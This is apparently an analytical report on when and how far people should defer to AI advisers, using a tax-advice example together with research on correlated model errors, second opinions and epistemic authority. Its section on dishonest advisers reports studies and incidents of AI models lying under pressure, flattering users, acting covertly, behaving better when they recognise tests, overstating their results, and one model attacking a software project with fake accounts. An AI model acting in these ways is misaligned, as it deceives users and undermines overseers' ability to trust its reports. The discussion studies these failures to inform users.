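Formal proofs, such as the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, are the best example. The main remaining risk is that the formal statement is not quite the one people wanted to prove, and a mathematician can check that without following the proof.

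Tests of computer code are less conclusive. If a program that should sort names alphabetically puts Baker before Adams, anyone who knows the alphabet can see that it has a fault. But a program that passes 20 tests may still fail on a name with an accent. Failing a well-chosen test is therefore strong evidence of an error, while passing it is weaker evidence that there isn't one.

The user can do a similar check on citations, for example by looking up the paragraph of official guidance that the tax AI cites for its "no". Finding that the paragraph does not exist, or that it applies to a different tax year, gives the user an undercutting defeater for the AI's answer. Right answers sometimes come with bad citations, so the user needs to know how often this happens before treating a bad citation as a sign that the answer is wrong.

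A "yes" is often easier to verify than a "no". If an AI says an expense is deductible, it can cite the rule that allows the deduction. If it says the expense is not deductible, the reason may be that no rule allows it, and the user would have to search all the rules to confirm that. A "no" is easiest to check when the AI can cite a rule that expressly excludes the expense.

### Doing the same reasoning again

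The user's first reading of the guidance lowered their credence in the AI's answer from 0.95 to 0.89. A second reading that reaches the same conclusion may add no information, though it will probably feel like confirmation. Suppose the user repeats their first conclusion 90% of the time, whether it was right or wrong. A second "deductible" is then equally likely whether or not the AI is wrong, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and their credence should stay at 0.89.

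Changing one's mind on a second look can be more informative, but it is hard to know which judgment to keep. *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement* examines diagnoses that experts made twice, months apart. Experts were more likely to reverse their diagnosis when they had been less confident the first time. When the two diagnoses conflicted, choosing the more confident one improved accuracy on "kind" cases, where most experts were right, and reduced it on "wicked" cases, where most were wrong. An expert looking at a single case cannot be sure which type it is.

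A check can therefore be accurate and still add nothing. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes this point about AI advice. An AI is useful to a person to the extent that it improves their decisions beyond what they already know, which is its marginal value. It can become more accurate without becoming more useful to an expert if it improves only on things the expert already knew. Likewise, a user who is right about tax 90% of the time can't help correct the AI if it is also right on all the questions the user gets right, but a user who knows nothing about tax can help by noticing that the AI has misread a date.

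### Asking a second AI

A second AI is quick and cheap to ask, and may know far more than the user. Whether it would catch the first AI's mistakes depends on how often the two go wrong on the same questions. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share of questions that both get wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula to study how often two models accept the same false claim. The next table applies it to two tax AIs that are each right 95% of the time.

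| Correlation between their errors | Share of the first AI's errors on which the second disagrees | Chance that an answer they agree on is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 0.3% |
| 0.26 | 70% | 1.6% |
| 0.36 | 61% | 2.1% |
| 0.6 | 38% | 3.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 5% |

Disagreement between the two is a serious warning at any correlation below 1. If they disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. Because they are equally reliable, the chance that the first is wrong rises from 5% to 50%. Agreement is less reassuring than most users would expect, since at a correlation of 0.36 it lowers the chance of error only from 5% to 2.1%.

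Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 models with downloadable weights, which judged claims as true or false. The correlations of 0.26 for pairs of models from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family are averages they found using one method of reading a model's verdict from its internal activity. Despite the lower correlation, choosing a model from a different family made little difference to how often both accepted a false claim. By that method, the rate was 8.9% for pairs from different families and 9.8% for pairs from the same family. By another method, it was slightly higher for pairs from different families.

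More accurate models may share more of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

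Asking many models is no solution. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. If k models have an average error correlation of φ, together they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With nine models and an average correlation of 0.391, this is 2.18, and adding more models of the same sort could never raise it above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, although independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The comparable number of independent votes for human annotators was 5.8. The models included some fairly old ones, such as GPT-4o, and the questions were ambiguous enough for people to disagree about many of them.

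Newer models also fail on the same problems. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%, more than twice the 2.3% that Chen predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. On problems like these, a user could consult many models without getting the right answer.

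A user can catch some errors without a second AI by asking about a claim and its opposite separately. Gorbett and colleagues tested models this way, asking, for example, whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. A model that says yes to both has contradicted itself and must be wrong about one. The tax user could ask in separate conversations whether the expense is deductible and whether it is non-deductible. This check will miss a mistake if the AI is consistent, accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one. Depending on the test, between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted in their written answers came with this kind of contradiction, so the check would have missed the rest.

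### Asking another person

*Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (Kempt and Nagel, 2021) proposes a "rule of disagreement" for doctors who use diagnostic AI. A doctor must get a second opinion from another doctor if the AI contradicts their diagnosis, but needs no further opinion if the AI confirms it.

Kempt and Nagel argue that two doctors who disagree can exchange reasons until one persuades the other, but a doctor cannot do this with a diagnostic AI. The doctor would have to accept the AI's diagnosis without being able to confirm it, or reject it without being able to explain what was wrong. They compare the AI to a colleague who gives a second opinion and dies before anyone can discuss it. They think the first doctor should not simply adopt the colleague's diagnosis, however good the colleague's record was, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for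 it. A doctor can now discuss the reasons for a diagnosis at length with a language model, which weakens the argument about exchanging reasons but not the one about responsibility.

The rule works only if the doctor reaches a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), a short article about their proposal, Kempt and Nagel warn that doctors may be tempted to look at the AI's diagnosis and then work backwards to make their own fit it.

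Whether the rule improves accuracy depends on how accurate the second person is. Suppose that the doctor, the AI and the second doctor are each right 85% of the time about whether a patient has a certain disease, and that they make mistakes independently. If the second doctor has the final say when the first disagrees with the AI, together they will be right 94% of the time, much more often than any of them alone.

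The same rule would harm the tax user. If a friend who is also right 70% of the time settled every disagreement between the user and the AI, the user's score would be 89%, compared with 95% for following the AI. Even when the user and the friend both think the AI is wrong, it is right 78% of the time. For the rule to help, the second person would have to be right in more than 89% of the disagreements. An accountant who is right 90% of the time would raise the score only slightly, to 95.3%.

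In these figures, the second person counts only as an extra vote. A good accountant will do more, perhaps by asking what the purchase was for and discovering a fact that neither the user nor the AI had considered. The user can then give that fact to the AI. It helps if the accountant doesn't know which answer came from the AI, and hasn't already asked the same AI.

Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, object that a second opinion takes time and may not settle the disagreement. They imagine a 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. The AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but the doctor would rather monitor the patient. The patient would have to wait for a second doctor, who might recommend a third option and may also be biased. Pozzi and colleagues also dispute the assumption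 that agreement between doctor and AI is unproblematic. In the tax example, the AI is wrong on about 2% of the questions where the user agrees with it, and someone who investigates only disagreements will miss these errors.

### Testing whether a person adds anything

A person can be less accurate than an AI and still have relevant information that the AI lacks. Alur and colleagues test for this by finding pairs of cases in which the algorithm's inputs are identical and swapping the expert's two decisions. If the expert has no relevant information beyond those inputs, swapping should correct errors about as often as it creates them. If swapping usually creates errors, the expert must have been able to tell the two cases apart.

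They applied the test to emergency doctors' decisions about 3,617 patients with bleeding in the stomach or gut. The doctors admitted 86% of the patients to hospital, but only 42% needed it, so their decisions were right 55% of the time. Admitting only patients with a Glasgow-Blatchford score above 7 would have been right 79% of the time, but it would have meant sending home 27% of those who needed care, whereas the doctors sent home about 1% of them.

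Alur and colleagues then compared 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine of the measurements behind the score. Swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would have increased the number of errors in 42 pairs and reduced it in two. In the rest it would have made no difference, because both patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. So the doctors were using information that the nine measurements left out. This does not show that they should overrule the score whenever they like, and an AI with access to more of the patients' information might have used it too.

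The tax user can run a similar test on old questions. They would pair each question on which the AI wrongly answered "no" with one on which it rightly answered "no" with equal confidence, and do the same for its "yes" answers. Then they would check whether their own answers distinguished the AI's wrong answers from its right ones. The AI makes about 15 errors in 300 questions, which gives 15 pairs. A user who is right 70% of the time, independently of the AI, would answer the two questions differently in about nine pairs, and answer both correctly in about seven of those. Someone guessing would get at least seven of the nine right about 9% of the time, so the result would be only weak evidence. With 600 questions, the evidence would usually be strong.

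The test can show that a person has extra information, but not how much it is worth. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, propose a way to measure this. Let R(D) be the best average payoff anyone could achieve by making ideal use of the AI's decisions D. If V is the person's judgment, the value it adds is

R(D and V) − R(D)

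Because the measure assumes ideal use of the information, it gives an upper limit on what the person could contribute. Guo and colleagues used the same approach to study how people detect deepfake videos. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the total value of the available information, and people's own judgments contained about 15%. People's judgments after seeing the AI's predictions contained only about 30%, so they left much of the information in those predictions unused.

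Guo and colleagues also tested whether extra information helps in practice. They asked 421 people to estimate house prices, then revise their estimates with help from one of two AIs. The AIs were about equally accurate, but one used two features of the houses that the participants couldn't interpret. That AI reduced people's errors by 6.2 percentage points, and the other by 6.0. When the display also highlighted where the AI had information that people lacked, the reductions were 6.9 and 5.3 points respectively. This highlighting seems to help, provided that the AI does have extra information.

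If only the number of right answers matters, the tax user's reading of the guidance adds nothing, because even ideal use of it would never change the AI's answer. It adds a little if accurate credences matter too, as the Brier scores showed. Evidence that only the user has can be worth much more. Suppose the user has a decisive fact that the AI lacks on one question in 50, and the AI gets half of those questions wrong. Supplying the fact each time would raise the share of right answers from 95% to 96%.

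## When to stop deferring: absurd answers and dishonest advisers

Some answers are so strange that they make people doubt the adviser. If the tax AI told the user to claim for the same desk every day for the rest of the year, most people would stop trusting it at once. The preemption view seems to rule out losing trust in this way, because a user who has set their own reasons aside has apparently given up the reasons they would use to object.

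### Four thousand pills an hour

Zagzebski imagines a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life. She thinks the patient may stop treating the doctor as an authority, because the patient is more sure that nobody should take so many pills than that the doctor is a good guide to their health. Lackey objects that the preemption view doesn't allow this. If the doctor's word has replaced the patient's own reasons about medicine, it has also replaced their reasons for thinking that 4,000 pills is too many. And on Zagzebski's account, a patient who kept trusting the doctor would be rational to accept the advice. Lackey's example is a pastor, trusted by his congregation on moral questions, who tells them that women are morally inferior to men.

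Grundmann defends preemption but agrees that Zagzebski's answer fails. A preempted reason has no weight, so the patient cannot use it to overturn the judgment that preempted it. Someone who is told that a red light is shining on some objects cannot disprove this by checking that the objects still look red. That person needs a different kind of evidence, such as a colleague's report that the informant was lying about the light.

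Grundmann therefore looks for reasons that preemption doesn't affect. Preemption excludes only domain-specific reasons, so laypeople can still use logic, the meanings of words, knowledge from other fields, and what other people think. They can also rely on their own sensations, since a doctor with a brain scan is no better than the patient at telling whether the patient is in pain. Nobody can accept on an expert's authority that there are no experts, so preemption doesn't apply to that claim either.

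Agreement among laypeople can be strong evidence. Grundmann imagines an expert at mental arithmetic who is right 90% of the time, and 1,000 laypeople who are each right slightly more than half the time. If all 1,000 independently reach the same answer, their agreement outweighs the expert's answer. On a yes-or-no question, independent agreement among 55 laypeople would be enough if each were right 51% of the time.

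Grundmann tries out these resources on eight "outrageous" judgments, meaning ones that strongly strike the hearer as false:

| What the expert says | What the layperson can still use against it |
|---|---|
| Doctor: take 4,000 pills an hour for life | If other doctors prescribed this, the layperson would have heard of it |
| Calculator: 2 + 2 = 5 | Textbooks and mathematicians disagree, and the calculator is no better than a layperson at so easy a sum |
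| Weather forecaster: it will rain potatoes tomorrow | Physics, since potatoes grow underground, where the wind can't easily lift them |
| Pastor: women are morally inferior to men | Other moral experts disagree |
| AI scientists: knowledge has turned out to be false | The meaning of "knowledge", since only truths can be known |
| Philosopher: there are no moral truths, numbers or experts | Most philosophers disagree about the first two, and the third undermines itself |
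| Friend at dinner: five people sharing a €242 bill owe €450 each | A share cannot be larger than the whole |
| Biologist: a theory that contradicts itself | Logic |

By Grundmann's count, the layperson can reject six of the eight. The exceptions are the pills and the pastor, but only for someone in a community with no access to outside opinion, who would have no sign that the advice was unusual. Grundmann concedes that such a person would be rational to accept it, and says that rational beliefs are sometimes false.

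He may not need to concede the pill example. Four thousand pills an hour is more than one a second, day and night, and people can see without medical knowledge that they couldn't keep this up while asleep. But 40 pills a day could also be fatal, and an isolated patient could not reject that advice in the same way.

Preemption is harder to accept in the pastor's case. A woman in his congregation knows many women, and it is difficult to see why his reputation should cancel what she has learned from them. A defender of preemption should probably reply that he was never an authority. The tax AI earned its authority by correctly answering questions whose answers others had established, whereas the pastor has only his congregation's trust.

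### Absurd answers that turned out to be true

Grundmann also argues that when an expert's claim seems absurd, this is poor evidence that the expert is wrong. The correct answer to the Monty Hall puzzle seems absurd to most people, and so does relativity theory's implication that two events can be simultaneous for one observer and not for another. Because experts make discoveries, they are especially likely to say things that conflict with what laypeople already believe. The sense that a claim is absurd therefore biases laypeople against experts, even though it is a useful warning in everyday life.

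AI has recently produced some striking examples. The Fourier transform breaks a signal, such as a sound recording, into its component frequencies. For a signal with n measurements, the usual fast method takes about n log n steps. Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that on 6 October OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that need very slightly fewer steps than this, both for the Fourier transform and for multiplying whole numbers. On 24 November OpenAI proved that, in a standard model of computation, the Fourier transform takes about n√(log n) steps and no fewer (Andreas Maier, *The FFT Is Not Optimal*, 2026). For a million measurements, ignoring constant factors, that is about 4.5 million steps instead of 20 million.

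The multiplication result exposes a weakness in Grundmann's method. The mathematician David Harvey wrote in an October 2026 note on the algorithm that n log n was widely believed to be the best possible. A layperson who asked around would have found expert opinion against the AI, and Grundmann's rule would have given them a good reason to reject a correct answer. Expert agreement is a poor check on an AI that is better than all the experts. The November proof did not depend on anyone's opinion, because a computer had checked it in Lean.

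### The winning ticket

Whether to believe an improbable answer also depends on how easily the adviser could have given that answer by mistake. Suppose a lottery has a million numbered tickets and one winner. An AI that names the winning number 99% of the time says that 482,913 won. This number had a one-in-a-million chance of winning, yet the user should be 99% sure that it did. If the AI had made a mistake, it could have named any of 999,999 wrong numbers, so it would very rarely have named this one.

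Now suppose the user asks the AI whether their own ticket has won. It says "yes" to 99% of winning tickets, but also to 1% of losing ones. If every ticket holder asked, about 10,000 losers would hear "yes", and so, almost certainly, would the one winner. A user who hears "yes" therefore has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of having won.

In both cases the answer had a prior probability of one in a million and the AI was 99% accurate. The cases differ because the question of which number won has almost a million wrong answers, while the question of whether a losing ticket won has only one, "yes".

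The user can take advantage of this by asking which number won without mentioning their own. If the AI names their number, they can be 99% sure they won. Telling the AI first which number they were hoping for would be a mistake, because if it then named that number in even one in ten of its errors, the chance that they had won would fall to about 1 in 1,000.

An absurd answer to a yes-or-no question is like the "yes" about the ticket. If the answer had a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, hearing it from an adviser that is right 99% of the time on true and false claims alike would raise that probability to only 9%. Hearing it from one that is right 99.9% of the time would raise it to 50%.

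Choosing the prior is the hard part. Many people would have thought the correct answer to the Monty Hall puzzle had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, without good reason to be so confident. A defender of preemption will add that a prior based on a layperson's own understanding of the subject is the kind of reason the layperson should set aside.

A user can get round this problem by treating the feeling of absurdity as a warning sign and testing how well it works. Suppose the AI is wrong on 5% of past tax questions, and that 40% of its wrong answers seem absurd to the user but only 0.5% of its right ones do. Absurdity then has a likelihood ratio of 80, so an answer that seems absurd has an 81% chance of being wrong, which is a good reason to reject it. In advanced mathematics, the same user might find 20% of an AI's wrong answers absurd and 10% of its right ones. If the AI were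 again wrong 5% of the time, an absurd answer would have only a 9.5% chance of being wrong, and the feeling would give the user almost no reason to doubt it.

### Knowing the truth and saying it

An adviser can also work out the right answer and then give a different one. Suppose an AI works out the right answer to 98% of yes-or-no questions and reports what it has worked out 97% of the time. It will give the right answer about 95% of the time, as often as an AI that is always honest but works out only 95% of the answers correctly. Their errors are likely to fall on different questions, though, because honest mistakes tend to occur on difficult questions, while lies may occur on easy ones where the adviser, or whoever built it, has something to gain.

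*False Authorities* (Jäger, 2024) builds this distinction into the definition of an epistemic authority. An authority must be able to help people reach the truth and must also reliably use that ability. In Jäger's terms, a quack wrongly believes they are competent, while a charlatan pretends to be competent without believing it. Neither term fits a competent person who deceives those who trust them.

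Lackey calls experts "predatory" if they use their authority as cover for abuse within their own field. In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021), she argues that the preemption view would leave their victims defenceless. Her main example is Larry Nassar, a USA Gymnastics team doctor who sexually abused hundreds of girls and young women under the pretence of medical treatment. Nassar probably had the knowledge to tell proper treatment from improper, which his patients lacked. Lackey argues that if a doctor's word replaces a patient's own medical reasons, the patient must believe a predatory doctor who assures her that a procedure is standard.

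Hexsel defends preemption by pointing out that, on his version, laypeople defer to what an expert believes. A lying doctor does not believe what he says, so his patient has not learned the doctor's opinion and has nothing to defer to. Hexsel admits that this defense may be too easy. It gives little help to a patient who can't tell that the doctor is lying.

He has a better argument for the case in which a doctor gives his assurance before the abuse begins. Once the patient has grounds for suspicion, she can reason that an honest doctor and an abuser would both say the procedure was standard. The assurance therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence that the doctor is honest. This reasoning requires only a general understanding of how people behave, not medical knowledge, so preemption doesn't stop her from using it.

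This is a good argument, but it shows only that the doctor's word cannot clear him of suspicion. It doesn't explain how a patient would come to suspect him, and Nassar's patients had strong reasons to trust him. He held a national post, and coaches and colleagues referred patients to him. To find out whether a procedure is proper, a patient needs evidence that would be different if the procedure were improper, such as an independent doctor's opinion.

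The same reasoning applies to an AI adviser. Asking it whether it is telling the truth is pointless if it would say "yes" either way. But a user who defers to it about tax can still doubt its honesty without accepting the total-evidence view, because its honesty is a separate subject.

### What a good record can miss

A long record of correct answers is weaker evidence against lying than against ordinary mistakes. Suppose a tax AI is honest about most things but lies on 2% of questions about whether to buy its developer's accounting software. If an audit includes ten such questions, the chance that the AI answers all of them honestly is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. To have a 95% chance of getting at least one lie, the auditor would need 149 such questions, and would have to think of asking them. Even then, a lie would look like any other wrong answer. And if the AI can recognize an audit and lies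 only at other times, adding more audit questions won't expose the lies.

Researchers have therefore tried to measure honesty separately from accuracy. Ren, Agarwal, Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, used neutral questions to find out what a language model treated as true, then put it under pressure to say something else. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. Most leading models do well on truthfulness tests, but they often lied under this pressure.

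Pressure can also come from a user who disagrees. In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues challenged three chatbots' answers to questions about mathematics and medicine. The chatbots switched from a right answer to a wrong one in about 15% of cases, and from wrong to right in about 44%. A chatbot that changes its answer just because the user objects is not giving an independent opinion, even if its answers seem to improve overall.

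OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o in April 2025 because the update had made the model too flattering. In *Introducing GPT-5*, published that August, OpenAI estimated that 4.8% of responses from an older model, o3, were deceptive in conversations representative of normal ChatGPT use, compared with 2.1% for GPT-5 when it reasoned before answering. When OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about images, o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

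*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes tests designed to elicit deception from models. Special training reduced the rate at which o3 acted covertly, for example by withholding relevant information, from 13% to 0.4%. But the models sometimes identified the situation as a test and behaved better when they did, so part of the improvement might disappear in normal use.

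Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) describes two models that tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but their write-ups overstated the results. Someone who read only the write-ups would have been misled about the models' own work.

The most serious case came from a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute. With internet access on and its cyber safeguards off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. When asked separately, the model often described such an attack as harmful, so ignorance alone does not explain its conduct. Anthropic called it "a severe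 form of dishonesty". Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also more often described the situation as a test, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

Most of these figures come from situations that researchers built to provoke bad behaviour, and several concern models that developers have since replaced. OpenAI's 2.1% is the closest to everyday use, but it averages many kinds of conversation. So none of the figures gives the probability that a tax AI is lying about a desk. They do show that a competent model can still be dishonest, and that a user can't assume the rate of dishonesty is zero.

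### Warnings about other sources

A dishonest adviser may try to discredit the people who could expose it. One way to do this is what the philosopher Endre Begby calls *evidential preemption*, in which a speaker makes a claim and warns the audience that others will deny it. Despite the similar name, this is separate from the preemption view. Butzer (2024), in *Against Evidential Preemption*, repeats Begby's example of the American broadcaster Bill O'Reilly, who told his audience in 2015 that President Obama would blame falling wages on an inherited recession, but that the real causes were machines and the high cost of doing business.

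Begby thinks such a warning can make it rational to disregard the opposing view when it comes. If people have good reason to trust a speaker's claim, they normally also have good reason to trust the speaker's assessment of the evidence for and against it. The warning implies that the speaker has already considered the other side's evidence and found it inadequate. It also leads people to expect the disagreement, so the disagreement should have less effect when it comes. In *Prejudice*, a review of Begby's 2021 book of the same name, McKenna describes the resulting beliefs as "inoculated" against contrary evidence.

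Butzer replies that the warning is evidence of disagreement, and should lower the hearer's confidence as soon as they hear it. Suppose the tax AI says that an expense is not deductible and adds that the user's accountant will say it is. The AI is right 95% of the time and the accountant 80%, and their errors are independent. If the user believes the prediction, their confidence in the AI's answer should fall at once from 95% to 83%. It should stay at 83% when the accountant disagrees as predicted, because the user has already allowed for the disagreement. A user who remains 95% confident throughout has given the accountant's opinion no weight because of the AI's warning.

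In a related objection, Thomas Kelly imagines two experts, each ready to warn the hearer against the other. A coin toss decides which one the hearer meets first. If the first warning were enough to neutralize what the second expert says, the hearer's belief would depend on the coin toss. Begby agrees that the warning has no force in this case, but he thinks it does when the hearer has good reason to trust the speaker and knows nothing about the critic.

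Begby is right that a trustworthy adviser can give useful information about a critic. If the AI says that the accountant is using last year's rules, the user can ask the accountant which rules they used. A vague warning that accountants can't be trusted is much less useful, and it is no evidence that the AI is honest, because a dishonest AI would have at least as much reason to give it.

Warnings of this kind can also help isolate a group, such as the cults that Lackey worries about. She argues that the more isolated a group is, the more easily its beliefs will survive its members' careful reflection. The members may not be reasoning badly. *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers* argues that seeking out like-minded people is not necessarily irrational and may sometimes be a person's best defence against systematic misinformation.

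Someone who finds most websites unreliable might therefore sensibly get nearly all their tax information from one good AI. But they may never discover that it has gone wrong, especially if it also chooses and summarizes what else they read. To guard against this, they could choose an outside source in advance, such as an accountant or the original guidance, and consult it occasionally even when nothing seems wrong.

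### How far to withdraw trust

One bad answer about purchases in a foreign currency is little evidence about home offices. Users should withdraw trust only as far as the cause of the problem is likely to reach:

| Sign | Where to withdraw trust |
|---|---|
| The answer contradicts itself or breaks a rule of arithmetic | This answer |
| It seems absurd, in a field where the AI's right answers seldom do | This answer, until the user has checked it |
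| The AI changes its answer when the user objects without giving new evidence | This answer and any others where the AI knows what the user hopes to hear |
| It keeps making errors on one kind of question | That domain |
| Its errors consistently favour its developer | Every question in which the developer has a similar interest |
| It invents evidence, or hides what it has done | Everything the user cannot check |
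| It behaves better when it can tell that it is in a test | Everything for which the user relies on its test results |

The last two signs cast doubt on the widest range of answers, because the user normally relies on the AI's own reports, or on its record, to judge everything else it says. Suppose a user thinks there is a 2% chance that their AI misreports its work whenever this would make it look successful. The AI then claims to have read an invoice that it could not have opened. If an AI that misreports its work makes such a claim in one task in 20, and an honest AI does so by mistake in one task in 1,000, the user's suspicion should rise from 2% to about 50%. A second, unrelated incident would raise it to about 98%.

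An AI that the user no longer trusts at all can still be useful when its answers are easy to check. For answers that are hard to check, the user needs a better source, and their own judgment may not be better. For example, suppose the user alone is right 70% of the time, while the AI makes honest mistakes on 5% of questions and lies on another 2%. The AI is still right 93% of the time.

An AI that lies on 2% of questions could tell all its lies about the user's most expensive decisions. The user might still ask it whether a desk is deductible, but go elsewhere for advice on whether to buy accounting software made by the AI's developer.

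## What a correct answer leaves out: understanding, values and skill

So far, this report has considered only accuracy as a reason for a user to think through a tax question. *Six Roles for Inclination* discusses a 2005 argument by the philosopher Michael Huemer that critical thinking is "epistemically irresponsible", because people who think for themselves get more answers wrong than people who trust experts. The tax figures support his argument. But people often want more from an inquiry than the right answer, and on some questions the AI's record doesn't show that it is more reliable than they are.

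### Knowing why

Jäger objects to preemption partly because he regards understanding as a main aim of inquiry. In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, he calls Zagzebski's approach "Hobbesian" and proposes a "Socratic" one. A Socratic authority gives people a belief to adopt and also helps them see how their own considerations fit among the reasons for and against it. The tax user might learn, for example, that the sentence they relied on is relevant but an exception two pages later overrides it.

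The philosopher Alison Hills describes understanding as a kind of know-how. On her account, someone who understands why a claim is true can explain it, defend the explanation against objections and refute rival explanations. A bare "no" from the AI gives the user none of these abilities. Suppose a desk isn't deductible because the user's children also do their homework at it. A user who knows this can work out that a second desk, used only for the business, might qualify, a possibility they may never think to ask about if they know only the answer.

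A person can have a true belief without understanding it. *Six Roles for Inclination* gives the example of someone who accepts economists' view that a large trade deficit can benefit a country, but whose own reasoning still suggests that a country, like a household, should stay out of debt. It may also be possible to understand something without believing it. In another example, a researcher called Ash works out why a species of cicada emerges every 13 years. Because 13 is prime, the cicadas seldom coincide with predators that appear every two, three or four years. This explanation is correct, but Ash stops believing it when a respected colleague reports having a better one. Ash could still explain and defend the theory as well as before.

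If that is right, a user can defer to the AI about what to believe and still gain understanding by thinking the question through. Doing both takes more of the user's time, but the user doesn't need a different credence for each.

### Passing on someone else's answer

Some people need to understand an answer because others will question them about it. Matilda, the cancer specialist who passes on a colleague's diagnosis to a patient, has what Lackey calls *isolated second-hand knowledge*, because she knows little or nothing relevant to the diagnosis beyond her colleague's word. The problem is the isolation, since she could have answered the patient's questions if the colleague had talked her through the scans, even though her knowledge would still have been second-hand.

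An accountant who passes on an AI's unexplained "no" is in the same position. Lackey's requirement applies to experts who flatly assert something in their own field, so the accountant could meet it by admitting that the answer came from an AI and that nobody has checked it, though the client might then question the fee. A user who fills in their own tax return has no client to satisfy, but a tax inspector may ask for their grounds. Lackey's case therefore gives people who must answer for a claim a reason to study it, but not a reason to believe it less.

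### Believe first, understand later

One objection to preemption is that laypeople should suspend judgment on a question until they understand it. Grundmann replies that they should first believe what the expert says and set aside their own domain-specific reasons. They can then work through those reasons "off-line", as a simulation, without basing the belief on them. If the simulated reasoning regularly reaches the expert's conclusions, they have become experts themselves and can start to rely on their own reasoning.

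This removes most of the conflict between deferring and understanding. A student who looks up the answer to an equation and then tries to derive it is doing what Grundmann describes, and nobody would advise the student to doubt the answer in the meantime. Whether this satisfies Jäger depends on what understanding requires. If understanding consists of the abilities Hills lists, a person can gain it by working through the reasons after accepting the answer. If they must also hold the belief because of those reasons, they will understand it only once they no longer need to defer.

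Learning the AI's answer first and looking for the reasons afterwards has a practical weakness. Somebody who already knows the answer is "no" can usually find an argument for "no", and may mistake this for understanding. It would be better to attempt the question first, then read the AI's answer and defer to it. Grundmann's version of preemption allows this, because people may use their own reasons until they learn the authority's judgment.

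Agreement with the expert is also an imperfect test of when a learner can stop deferring. The tax user, who is right 70% of the time, agrees with the AI on 68% of questions if their errors are independent. A user as reliable as the AI would agree with it on about 90%, and a user who never made a mistake would agree on 95%. Only someone who had learned to reproduce the AI's errors would agree with it every time. A rising rate of agreement is a good sign for a beginner, but an advanced student who treats every remaining disagreement as their own error will learn the AI's mistakes too. A better test is how well the student answers old questions whose answers are established.

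With the most capable advisers, the second stage may never end. No human has read the whole AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so for now even professional mathematicians can only believe the theorem and try to understand parts of the proof.

### What the user wants

The AI's record on whether expenses are deductible doesn't cover whether a user should claim them. Suppose the AI correctly puts the chance that an expense is deductible at 70%. Claiming it would save £300 if it is deductible and cost £500 in penalties if it isn't, so the user would gain £60 on average. But a user who would pay more than £200 to avoid the worry of a dispute with the tax office should not claim it, because a 30% chance of that worry outweighs the £60. An AI that simply advises claiming the expense has made an assumption about how much the user minds disputes.

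The user is normally the better judge of that subject. Philosophers call this *first-person authority*, and because of it Grundmann allows patients to trust their own sensations over a doctor's brain scan. The patient's reasons lie outside the doctor's domain because they come from feeling the pain rather than studying it.

The same explanation suggests how far first-person authority extends. People can usually tell what they feel and want now, but they have no inner access to how they will feel next year. A self-employed user offered a salaried job knows that they dread having a manager, but an AI with good data on people who made the same change might better predict whether they would still mind after a year. It is still up to the user to decide how much income they would give up to avoid a manager.

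### Moral advice

Suppose a client has overpaid the user by £400 without noticing, and the user asks the AI whether it would be wrong to keep the money. Many philosophers find it odder to defer on such a question than to defer to a geographer about where a city is.

Hills opposes deferring on moral questions because she thinks a good person needs to understand why an action is right. Someone who returns the £400 only because an adviser told them to does the right thing without appreciating the reasons for it. Sarah McGrath, whom Lackey quotes, raises a different problem, which is that experts are easiest to identify when there is an independent check on who gets things right, and morality has no such check. Anyone can see whether it rains as forecast, but people who dispute a moral verdict will usually also dispute any test of it.

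Paulina Sliwa argues that moral advice is useful because it can "put an end to one's reflections". A person who worries that self-interest is distorting their judgment can't fix this by thinking harder, since self-interest may distort that thinking too. Lackey gives a similar example in setting out the case for preemption. Someone who is bad at recognizing sexist remarks, and has a colleague who is good at it, would do worse by weighing the colleague's opinion against their own than by deferring, because the prejudices that make them miss such remarks could also affect the weighing.

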